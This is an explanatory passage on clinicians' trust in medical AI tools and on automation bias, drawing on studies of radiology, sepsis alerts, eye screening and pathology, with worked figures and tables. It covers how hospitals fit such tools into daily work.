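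*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an AI model that used tools and showed its reasoning with a version that did not. Physicians distrusted correct outputs 4.6% of the time with the first and 52.9% with the second. They trusted incorrect outputs at similar rates (23.9% and 27.4%). The first comparison is based on small numbers (5 cases and 37), but the results suggest that showing the reasoning reassures physicians about good advice more than it helps them spot bad advice.

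### After a visible mistake

Some errors are obvious to the clinician, such as a flag on a patch of blurred image where no artery runs. A single error should usually change her opinion of the tool very little. In the example above, one more wrong flag would lower her estimate from 24/30 (0.80) to 24/31 (0.77).

People often react more strongly than that. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers found that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. If our radiologist counted one wrong flag as five, her estimate would drop to 24/35, or 0.69, slightly lower than where she began.

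This need not contradict the finding by Logg and colleagues that people prefer algorithmic advice, since someone can start out trusting a machine and then judge it harshly once it errs. A strong reaction is also sometimes justified. If the software flags something that no competent reader would take for a clot, that may be a sign that it fails on a whole class of images. The clinician should then distrust it on those images, but not on all the others.

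Asking clinicians to report a tool's errors may also lower their trust in it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) found that, on a task with objectively correct answers, people who gave a system feedback came to trust it less and think it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response. If a hospital has its radiologists log every false flag, they could therefore come to trust the software less even as it improves.

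### Radiologists who underweight the AI

These experiments on aversion and appreciation mostly tested ordinary people making forecasts or estimates. Agarwal and colleagues instead tested 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw predictions from CheXpert, an academic program from 2019 that gives a probability for each of several conditions. Beforehand, the radiologists read about the program's past performance and saw its output on fifty example cases. Most seem to have thought well of it, since only 16% called it inaccurate in a survey afterwards.

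The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists. Showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the predictions by 18%. The predictions improved accuracy when the program gave a condition a low probability and reduced it when the probability was intermediate, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the specialists'.

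To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information. Their model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that he does not. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

final log-odds = 0.88 × (log-odds from own reading) + 0.26 × (evidence from the AI)

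An ideal reader would give both a weight of 1, after allowing for any overlap between them. Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives a 20% chance of disease, and the AI supplies new evidence that multiplies the odds by nine. With full weights, she should put the chance at 69%, but with the weights above she puts it at 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect".

The researchers attribute the harm that the predictions sometimes did to a second mistake, because automation neglect alone would move radiologists too little in the right direction, which still brings them closer to the truth. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, and the AI's prediction is 30%. Because 30% is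 well above 10%, she takes it as further evidence of disease and raises her estimate. But the AI's lower estimate was probably based on the same shadow, so she should have lowered hers. By the researchers' calculation, ignoring this overlap would move radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments.

The effect also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom did improve with the AI. Still, given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases would be best left to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They add that this could change if radiologists learned to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly, and call for longer studies of whether training or experience would teach them to.

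### Five years with a clot detector

The longest record of clinicians' experience with such a tool is in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026). It covers 117,063 scans for suspected lung clots, read by 389 radiologists at an American academic health system between 2012 and 2024. The system's eight sites introduced a clot detector at different times, from August 2019 to July 2022. When the software flagged a clot, it moved the scan up the queue and showed an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious spot. Radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so in practice the alert served as a check during the reading.

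The team had both the software's result and the radiologist's diagnosis for 53,880 scans:

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the scan | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| Software did not flag it | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The average radiologist agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this to mean that radiologists accept negative results more readily. However, much of the gap would appear even if radiologists never saw the software's results. Two readers working separately might each catch 90% of clots and correctly clear 98% of healthy patients. If 10% of patients have a clot and the readers' errors are unrelated, the second reader will agree with 97% of the first reader's negative results but only 75% of the positive ones, because most patients are healthy.

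Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive flags in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. The share of unflagged scans in which they diagnosed a clot hardly changed, staying at 2% to 3%.

Rejection rates varied widely between radiologists. The median radiologist rejected about 20% of flags at first and later none. Radiologists at the 95th percentile rejected about 65% at first, 30% by year two and about 50% by year five. Part of this spread is probably chance, because many radiologists saw few flags in a year. A radiologist who sees two flags and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%. Women rejected a smaller share of flags than men (11.6% against 18.0%), and years of experience made no clear difference.

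Habit may also explain some of the lasting differences in how much clinicians trust a tool. A radiologist who accepts every flag without checking it will not notice the wrong ones, and one who ignores every flag will not learn of clots that she missed and the tool caught. Either habit keeps her from seeing the evidence that might change it, so two colleagues who started with similar opinions could differ widely in their trust for years.

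Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had a rough measure of checking, namely how often a radiologist moved her cursor over the preview image before signing her report. They divided the radiologists into four groups by this measure:

| Share of alerts the radiologist hovered over | Agreement with positive flags |
|---|---|
| 8% | 80.9% |
| 18% | 87.7% |
| 26% | 90.9% |
| 45% | 80.8% |

The researchers suggest that the first group mostly bypassed the alerts and trusted their own reading, while the last group looked closely at the alerts and found reasons to reject some. They call the third group's behaviour a possible "sweet spot". That label is too generous without knowing who was right, because the group that agreed most may also have accepted the most false alarms. Causation could also run the other way, since a radiologist who doubts a flag has more reason to look at the preview.

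Follow-up scans give limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the software was right. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had rejected the software's flag on the first scan, both found no clot on the second in 65% of cases and both found one in 31%. This disagreement never recurred on the second scan. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software did not flag, both found no clot on the second scan in 54% of cases, and the radiologist alone diagnosed one again in 31%.

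The 54% is not the radiologists' error rate, because treatment can clear a clot within a month. Even when the tool and the radiologist had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one on the second in only 36% of cases. Some of the rejected flags were probably real clots, since 31% were followed by a second scan on which both found a clot. When both had found nothing at first, at most 13% of second scans had any other result. But the percentages imply that only about 26 patients with a rejected flag returned, and patients who return for another scan are not typical.

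### Learning or automation bias?

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three explanations for the fall in rejections. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right. They may have developed automation bias, following the flags instead of weighing the evidence themselves. Or the hospital's incentives may have changed their behaviour, since a radiologist who wrongly rejects a flag is easy to blame.

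Rejection rates alone cannot tell learning from automation bias. These invented figures show what might happen to every 100 flags in each case:

| | Correct flags rejected | Wrong flags rejected | Total rejected | Wrong flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, first year | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Learning, year two | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Automation bias, first year | 2 | 28 | 30 | 0 |
| Automation bias, year two | 2 | 10 | 12 | 18 |

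Learning and automation bias both produce the observed fall from 30% to 12%. The number of flagged scans that radiologists report correctly rises from 80 to 98 with learning, but falls from 98 to 80 with automation bias.

Agarwal and colleagues' results make it plausible that radiologists learn from experience with a tool, because those who begin by underweighting a good one have room to improve. But many of the radiologists in the hospital study had little chance to learn from their own cases. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month and the software flagged about one in nine, so seeing 20 flags would have taken nearly three years. The busiest quarter of radiologists, who read most of the scans, saw far more flags but accepted about the same share as their colleagues. This is slight evidence against radiologists learning from their own cases, though they also learn from one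 another.

The workload gives some support to automation bias as an explanation. The average number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month after the software arrived, and busier people may check less. Death rates do not help decide the matter. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe them as roughly unchanged, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, more than chance would easily explain. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and a larger share of emergency patients, so the rise may have nothing to do with the software.

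Neither explanation accounts for the number of clots diagnosed. If radiologists came to accept flags they would once have rejected, they should have diagnosed more clots. The software flagged about 11% of scans, so the change would have raised diagnoses from about ten per 100 scans to nearly twelve. No such rise is apparent, although the monthly rate varied enough to hide part of it. Perhaps the software raised fewer false alarms over time, leaving radiologists fewer flags to reject. The mix of hospitals also changed, as three smaller sites joined during 2020. The team counted time from the first installation in 2019 and gave each site equal weight in the average.

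To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which flags were correct, including the ones radiologists accepted. An expert panel could reread every flagged scan from each year without seeing the software's result or the original report. Under either explanation, radiologists would reject fewer correct flags over time. They would keep rejecting the wrong flags if they had learned, but accept more of them if automation bias had grown.

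Rereading only the scans on which radiologist and software disagreed would take less work, but it would miss the wrong flags that radiologists had accepted. A high agreement rate doesn't rule out these errors either. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reported that radiologists and software at Northwell Health, another American hospital group, agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans, but that figure includes any false alarms the radiologists accepted.

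Recording each radiologist's diagnosis before the alert appears would also help. A hospital could hide the alerts on a random sample of scans and check whether its radiologists still found the same clots, or researchers could use deliberately wrong flags in an experiment that put no real patients at risk. Any of these studies would have to follow the same radiologists over time and note each software update. Otherwise, researchers could mistake an improvement in the tool for an increase in radiologists' trust.

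## How a tool is fitted into daily clinical work

How a clinician responds to an alert depends partly on where it appears and what she is doing at the time. Before a tool can become part of daily work, a hospital has to decide who sees the output first, where it appears, who must act on it, what they write down, and which older task, if any, people can stop doing. Most tools take more arranging than the ECG machine, which was easy to fit in because its text appears on a tracing that the doctor was going to read anyway.

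### Routines as described and as performed

In *Rationalizing Medical Work* (1997), the Dutch sociologist Marc Berg studied several decision tools, including de Dombal's abdominal pain program, and argued that a tool and the medical work around it reshape each other. Staff change how they work to give the tool the information it needs, as doctors did when they filled in de Dombal's forms. Developers change the tool to suit the staff, often by narrowing what it does or tying it to one hospital's patients.

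*Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003) distinguishes between a routine as described and a routine as performed. The description is the general idea of how a job is done, which staff know and may write down as a protocol. The performance is what particular people do on a particular day. No description covers every situation, so people have to improvise, and their improvisations can later become part of the description.

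### Sepsis Watch, from score to bedside

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can cause organ failure and death. It needs quick treatment but is hard to recognise early, and experts do not agree on a definition. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had already tried a warning that popped up in patients' electronic records. For some high-risk patients it appeared more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). Clinicians there also thought that most failures in treating sepsis happened after detection, because staff did not complete all the later steps.

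In November 2018 the hospital launched a new tool, Sepsis Watch, in its emergency department. This time the output went to a nurse instead of the doctor. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe how an alert travels:

1. Every hour, a model uses the electronic record to estimate each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Every five minutes, separate software checks whether any patient already meets the hospital's criteria for it.
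2. The results appear on a tablet as coloured cards, black for patients who meet the criteria and red for those at high risk. A nurse from the rapid response team, which treats deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, carries the tablet.
3. The nurse phones the senior emergency doctor responsible for the patient.
4. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. The nurse may not make the diagnosis, and moves the card to the "Treatment" page only if the doctor agrees.
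5. The nurse adds a note to the patient's record, so that the doctors who take over know what remains to be done, and keeps checking that staff complete each treatment on time.

On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and another seven were at high risk. The developers set the threshold for a red card partly to limit the nurse's workload, aiming for no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. Only about one high-risk alert in five was correct, so somebody still had to sort through them.

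The developers designed all this to add to existing care. Emergency doctors still had to look for sepsis themselves, and they also had to answer phone calls about it.

### The work that nobody planned

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews from early 2019 with seven of the emergency doctors and eight of the nurses. One doctor said that every call was "completely disruptive to workflow", and even less helpful when it brought no new information. Another had noticed that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection, seemed to bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later.

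That doctor may well have been right. The model's inputs include the tests and drugs that doctors have ordered, because these improve its predictions. But an order for blood cultures predicts sepsis partly because a doctor already suspects an infection. Including such orders can therefore make the model's alerts less useful to the person who receives them.

Some doctors also worried about being sued if they decided against treatment and the patient developed sepsis. The nurses could not see the patients they were phoning about, and they hardly knew the doctors they called. When doctors asked why the software had flagged a patient, the nurses could not tell them. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse Dina Sarro recalled in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

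The nurses found ways to make the calls more welcome, and the routine they performed soon differed from the one the developers had described:

| | As designed | As nurses often performed it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | See a black or red card and phone the doctor | Read the patient's chart first, and sometimes wait for more results |
| Timing | Call about each patient | Group several patients into one call and avoid shift changes |
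| The call | Report the risk and ask about treatment | Ask whether it is a good time, then mention something from the chart |
| Keeping track | Use the tablet | Use the tablet and a standard paper form |

Reading the chart let a nurse show that she knew the case and was not just passing on a computer's message. Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, call such efforts "repair work" because the new tool had disrupted relations between staff and the nurses had to mend them. Royer notes in her summary of their report, also titled *Repairing Innovation* (2020), that the calls reversed the usual hierarchy, with nurses now raising a diagnosis with senior doctors. The repair work was also tiring, and HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* relays a report that it took a toll on the nurses' well-being.

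Waiting for more results before phoning may also have disadvantaged patients. The nurse is better prepared for the call, but she gives up some of the early warning the tool was meant to provide.

Some of these improvisations became official. Sendak and colleagues report that the developers had not planned for nurses to read the chart before calling, yet Sandhu and colleagues list it as a normal step in the workflow. After the interviews, the hospital also stopped requiring calls about patients whose doctor had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis. When a doctor had ordered a treatment but nobody had given it, the Sepsis Watch nurse originally told the nurse in charge of intake, who was supposed to pass the message on. Under the later procedure, she phoned the patient's nurse directly.

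It is less clear how much the software contributed to patients' care. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* states that the share of patients who received the full set of recommended treatments within three hours doubled after the launch. This figure must come from a stricter measure or a different group of patients than Sendak and colleagues' baseline data, in which 51% of emergency patients with sepsis had already received antibiotics and two key tests within three hours, a share that could not double. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the model's effect from that of the phone calls. Elish and Watkins wondered whether care improved because the nurses' calls kept sepsis on doctors' minds.

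*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a study of a different tool in two emergency departments, raises a similar puzzle. About 55% of the time, nurses reported that they had told the doctor or other clinician in charge about a possible case, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. This fits the idea that an alert works only if someone passes it on, but nurses may also have been quicker to speak up about patients who looked ill.

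After some trial and error, Goshen Health, an American health system, chose unit secretaries to relay sepsis alerts, according to Infection Control Today (2026). The secretaries are always at a workstation, so they see the alert and can take it to a clinician for confirmation. If the clinician still suspects sepsis, staff write the time of the alert on a paper sheet and pass the case to the nurse.

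### Eye screening in Thailand

The Duke nurses could count on having a result to pass on, but nurses in Thailand using an eye-screening tool from Google often got none. Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied the tool's use in 11 clinics in 2018 and 2019 for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). The tool looked for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Nurses had long photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take weeks to reply. With the tool, a patient could have a result during the same visit.

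In the first six months, however, the software rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. The developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong results. A good photograph of the back of the eye requires a dark room, so that the pupil widens, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Nurses were also working quickly through long queues. Uploading each image for analysis over slow internet connections added to the delays.

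Under the original study protocol, a patient whose image the software could not grade had to see a specialist, often at another hospital on another day. Some of these patients had to travel and miss work even though the nurse saw no sign of disease in the image. Nurses retook images, grew frustrated, and in some cases warned patients about the possible trip, which discouraged some patients from taking part.

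The researchers then changed the protocol so that an eye specialist first reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records, instead of these patients being referred automatically. This restored some of the work the software was supposed to save the specialist, but it spared patients unnecessary journeys.

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues reported on a larger study of more than 7,600 patients at nine sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The software caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while retina specialists reading the same images caught 84.8%. These results show that the software could be accurate in ordinary clinics, but not whether the nurses' work had become easier.

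### Radiographers and radiologists in Denmark

Software can also take over a task that a person used to do, as it did in two Danish radiology departments. *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices* (Galsgaard and Buch, 2025) is based on 12 months of observing and interviewing staff there in 2022 and 2023.

One department used software to grade osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint, in knee X-rays. Before that, patients often waited a long time for someone to read the image. The software graded it within 25 seconds, and the radiographer, whose job had been to take good images, not interpret them, told the patient the result. If the software found no osteoarthritis, the patient had an MRI scan within two hours.

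On the first day, an experienced radiographer who was supervising a colleague disagreed with the software's diagnosis of osteoarthritis. A senior radiologist also saw no osteoarthritis, so the radiographer broke the protocol and sent the patient for an MRI. The project team later discussed having a person check every result, but decided against it because the checks would use up the staff time that the software was meant to save. They left the protocol as it was and told the radiographers little about the error.

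Radiographers began checking the software's results anyway. One took "an extra look" at each X-ray and consulted a senior colleague after any strong disagreement with the software. This radiographer enjoyed learning to read the images, but the checks and consultations lengthened each examination, and some colleagues were uneasy about doing work they hadn't been trained for. A manager maintained that radiographers "definitely make the decision" about what to do but "do not make the assessment" of the image. The two seem hard to separate, since deciding whether to follow a doubtful result means judging the image.

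The other department used software in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram without seeing each other's conclusions. The software replaced the first reader only in cases it rated low-risk.

The second reader's screen showed the first reader's name, which unintentionally revealed the software's assessment. If the first reader was the software, the second reader knew it had rated the case low-risk, and if it was a colleague, she knew the software had rated the risk higher. The second reading was therefore no longer independent of the first. One radiologist described checking the software's marks for errors instead of reading the whole image with an open mind.

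The head of department held that the doctor alone was always responsible for the diagnosis. Some of the radiologists were less sure what would happen if they and the software made a mistake together. One started rechecking every mark after learning that two colleagues had missed a tumour that the software had flagged, and spent much longer on each image. These accounts show that some of the time saved on reading went into checking, but not whether either department saved time overall, because Galsgaard and Buch did not time the work before and after.

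### Why settings have to vary

Staff have to improvise less if the tool suits their clinic to begin with. Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *It depends*, cite the 21% of ungradable cases in Thailand as an example of how results from the laboratory may not carry over to a clinic. They tried out prototype software for chest X-rays with 13 radiologists at five sites in Kenya and two in Denmark, and found four settings that might need to differ:

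| Setting | What radiologists wanted |
|---|---|
| What the tool does | With 100 X-rays waiting, to see urgent ones first; at a quiet imaging clinic, to check a finished report for anything missed |
| Which findings it reports | Subtle ones for senior radiologists, who found flags on obvious ones a waste of time |
| How certain it must be | More false alarms for a collapsed lung, which can kill, than for scarring |
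| How it marks a finding | A box around a fracture; a coloured overlay for a collapsed lung, which covers a larger area |

The right setting could also depend on the patient. A collapsed lung is an emergency in someone who has just walked in, but doctors may already be treating it in a patient on a ward. Software that analyzes only the X-ray would move both patients to the top of the queue. The right setting could even depend on the day of the week. A radiologist at a busy Kenyan hospital was willing to accept more false alarms on a Friday to avoid leaving a critical case unread over the weekend.

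These were the radiologists' preferences in trial sessions, not results from routine use. Several found it hard to choose a threshold because they could not picture how it would affect their work.

Zając and colleagues recommend letting users adjust the settings themselves. Experienced radiologists would probably welcome this, but it could make the output harder to interpret. If two colleagues choose different thresholds, an X-ray without a flag means something different for each of them. Differences in how often they override the software would also partly reflect their settings. As a compromise, each department could fix the thresholds and review them regularly, leaving individuals to choose only how the marks look.

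### What makes a routine last

At each of these sites, staff did work that the original plan had left out, but the organisations differed in whether they noticed it and changed the plan. At Duke, nurses could send comments through a short survey on the tablet, and a committee of nurses, doctors and managers met every month and could change the workflow. A nurse who joined later would therefore learn to read the chart before calling as part of the job. In the Danish knee clinic, the managers knew about the extra checks but left them out of the protocol. Without breaking any rule, a new radiographer might never learn to make them, or might stop making them on a busy day.

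A routine is also more likely to last if the people who do the extra work benefit from it. The Sepsis Watch nurses mostly liked their new role, and several said they enjoyed the detective work. They also received regular figures on how the programme was doing. The emergency doctors got interruptions and little feedback, and they trusted the tool less. Several asked to hear about cases they had missed and the software had caught, which would have given them a reason to take the calls.

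Clinics also need a plan for unusual cases. The Thai protocol covered images that the software could not grade, but it put the burden on patients and left nurses to explain it. The knee clinic had no clear instructions for marks unrelated to arthritis, and one of the managers admitted not knowing what to do with them.

Hospitals can easily underestimate the staff time all of this takes. Sendak and colleagues estimated that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of work, not counting the students and trainees who helped. The Duke team also created a full-time post to work with the departments involved. Another hospital could obtain the model without doing any of this work. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, describes a test of the model on 205,005 patient visits at another health system, Summa Health. Such a test can show whether the predictions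 remain accurate elsewhere, but not whether anyone there would make the phone calls or doctors would listen to them.

The evidence comes from a handful of sites, most of them studied in their first year or so, and the Duke team was largely describing its own project. Four of the 15 people Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped develop the tool. Still, a hospital can check its own routine fairly easily by watching what happens when the usual nurse or radiographer is away. If alerts go unanswered or nobody checks the doubtful results, the routine depended on that person. The hospital should then write down what she did and give her colleagues time to do it.

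## Accepting the tool's errors and losing unaided skill

The Danish radiographers started checking the knee software because they had seen it make a mistake. Usually nobody points out such mistakes, and a clinician can then make what psychologists call a commission error or an omission error. She makes a commission error when she acts on a false finding, for example by reporting a clot where the software has marked a patch of blur. An omission error would be missing a real clot because the software did not mark it. Both can result from automation bias, since a clinician who follows the tool may not evaluate its marks or look for anything it left unmarked.

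Omission errors are harder to guard against and to study. Suppose software reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a clot. It marks 90 of the clots, misses ten and puts false marks on 18 healthy patients' scans. A radiologist working alone would have found eight of the ten missed clots, but with the software she searches unmarked scans less carefully and finds five. She also accepts six of the false marks. An auditor would have to reread 108 marked scans to find the six false diagnoses, but 892 unmarked scans to find the three clots the radiologist would have caught on her own.

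Most experiments give clinicians a wrong answer and count how many accept it, so they provide more evidence about commission errors than omission errors. Some of the best evidence on omission errors is still the American mammography study in which radiologists were less likely to catch a cancer when they used the software. They may have been searching less carefully where the software had left no mark.

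### Why clinicians go along with a wrong answer

One proposed cause is anchoring, in which a person's judgment stays too close to the first answer she sees. A radiologist who opens a scan already labelled "suspicious" may look for features that fit the label and stop when she finds some. Similarly, according to a brief from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, clinicians may be less likely to think of rarer diagnoses once a tool has suggested a plausible one.

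People may also search less carefully when a machine is searching too. AHRQ notes that this gets worse as tools improve, because clinicians who rarely find an error become less vigilant. Some direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, which found that users' eyes travelled a shorter distance when software marked growths for them. A shorter path could also mean a more efficient search, so this does not show that they missed anything.

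Time pressure could add to both problems, since accepting an answer is quicker than checking it. The last proposed cause is diffused responsibility. When two parties share a task, each may count on the other to catch mistakes. Some of the Danish breast radiologists were unsure who would be at fault if they and the software both made an error, and a radiologist who feels less responsible may check less carefully. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments below did not vary who was responsible for the diagnosis.

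### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

A 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues made automation bias in radiology a prominent issue. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, covers the experiment in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how likely an image is to show cancer. They saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main part of the experiment.

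| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists chose the wrong BI-RADS category more than half the time when the tool suggested a wrong one. However, they did not read the same mammograms without suggestions. They may have made some of these errors anyway, since neighbouring categories are easy to confuse.

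*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a small study in which nine readers rated the same 20 brain scans with and without AI marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Some of the marks pointed to harmless variations in the arteries. On scans with these false marks, the least experienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when unaided, but in only seven with the marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

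The marks clearly changed the inexperienced readers' minds, since the same people were looking at the same scans. The difference between the groups is less certain because each had only three readers. It also conflicts somewhat with the mammography experiment, where experience helped radiologists but did not fully protect them. One possible reason is that readers can check a mark on an artery by looking at the artery, whereas a suggested category gives them nothing specific to inspect.

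### Flawed advice from a language model

Doctors can also get advice from chatbots, which write out a diagnosis and the reasoning for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a randomised trial of how doctors respond when that advice is wrong. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

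Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

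Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the group given flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, it scored about 28 points lower on the three with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

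The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Because the researchers planted the errors, the results show what happens when a chatbot is wrong but don't measure how often it is wrong.

### Tumour cells and a ten-second countdown

Pathologists often estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few. One common test needs at least 25%. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later while seeing estimates from a real AI program. The program was highly accurate on about half the images and noticeably wrong on the others. In each round, half the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

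The AI improved the estimates on average. Without the countdown, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and with it from 15.3 to 12.2. But in 67 of 560 assessments, the expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% line. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 (7% of all assessments) introduced one.

The estimates improved even though these switches did more harm than good, because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still lead to the wrong decision. If the true share is 22%, an expert who moves from 15% to 26% is more accurate than before, but she now wrongly believes that the sample is good enough to test.

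Rosbach and colleagues treat the 7% as the rate of automation bias and note that an earlier review found 6% to 11% in other specialties. The figure could be too high, because experts' estimates of tumour cells vary considerably and some would have gone from right to wrong on a second look without any AI. A second unaided round would have shown how many. But the 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with. It therefore understates how often experts give up a correct answer when the AI contradicts it.

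These harmful switches occurred in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), and the researchers conclude that hurrying makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, that difference could easily be due to chance.

There is firmer evidence that the experts leaned on the AI more when hurried. A standard measure of this is the weight of advice:

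weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 20%, the AI says 40% and she settles on 30%, the weight she gives the AI's estimate is 10/20, or 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). A ten-second countdown only crudely reproduces the pressure of a pathologist's working day, which comes from a backlog of unread samples, and the effect there could be larger or smaller.

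The researchers call this movement towards the AI anchoring, but giving the AI's estimate a weight near one half is not in itself a mistake. If the expert and the AI are about equally accurate and err independently, averaging their estimates is the best she can do. The problem is that the experts also moved towards the AI, though by less, when its estimate was worse than their own. More experienced experts gave it less weight, which would have reduced the effect of both its errors and its good advice.

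### When the outcomes contradict the AI

Participants in these experiments did not find out whether the AI was right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would stop believing a wrong AI if they could see the results for themselves. The study analysed responses from 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another.

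Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, she rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the correct rating was 50 for both types. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

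| | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the labels made sense at first, because the physicians had no other information. But they still believed the labels after sixty patients, perhaps partly because following them kept them from seeing some of the evidence. In the first experiment, the average physician withheld the drug from only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, too few to learn how such patients fare without it.

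Trust does not explain who followed the labels. In the first experiment, the physicians also rated the AI's reliability and their attitudes to AI in general, and neither rating made a detectable difference to how they gave out the drug.

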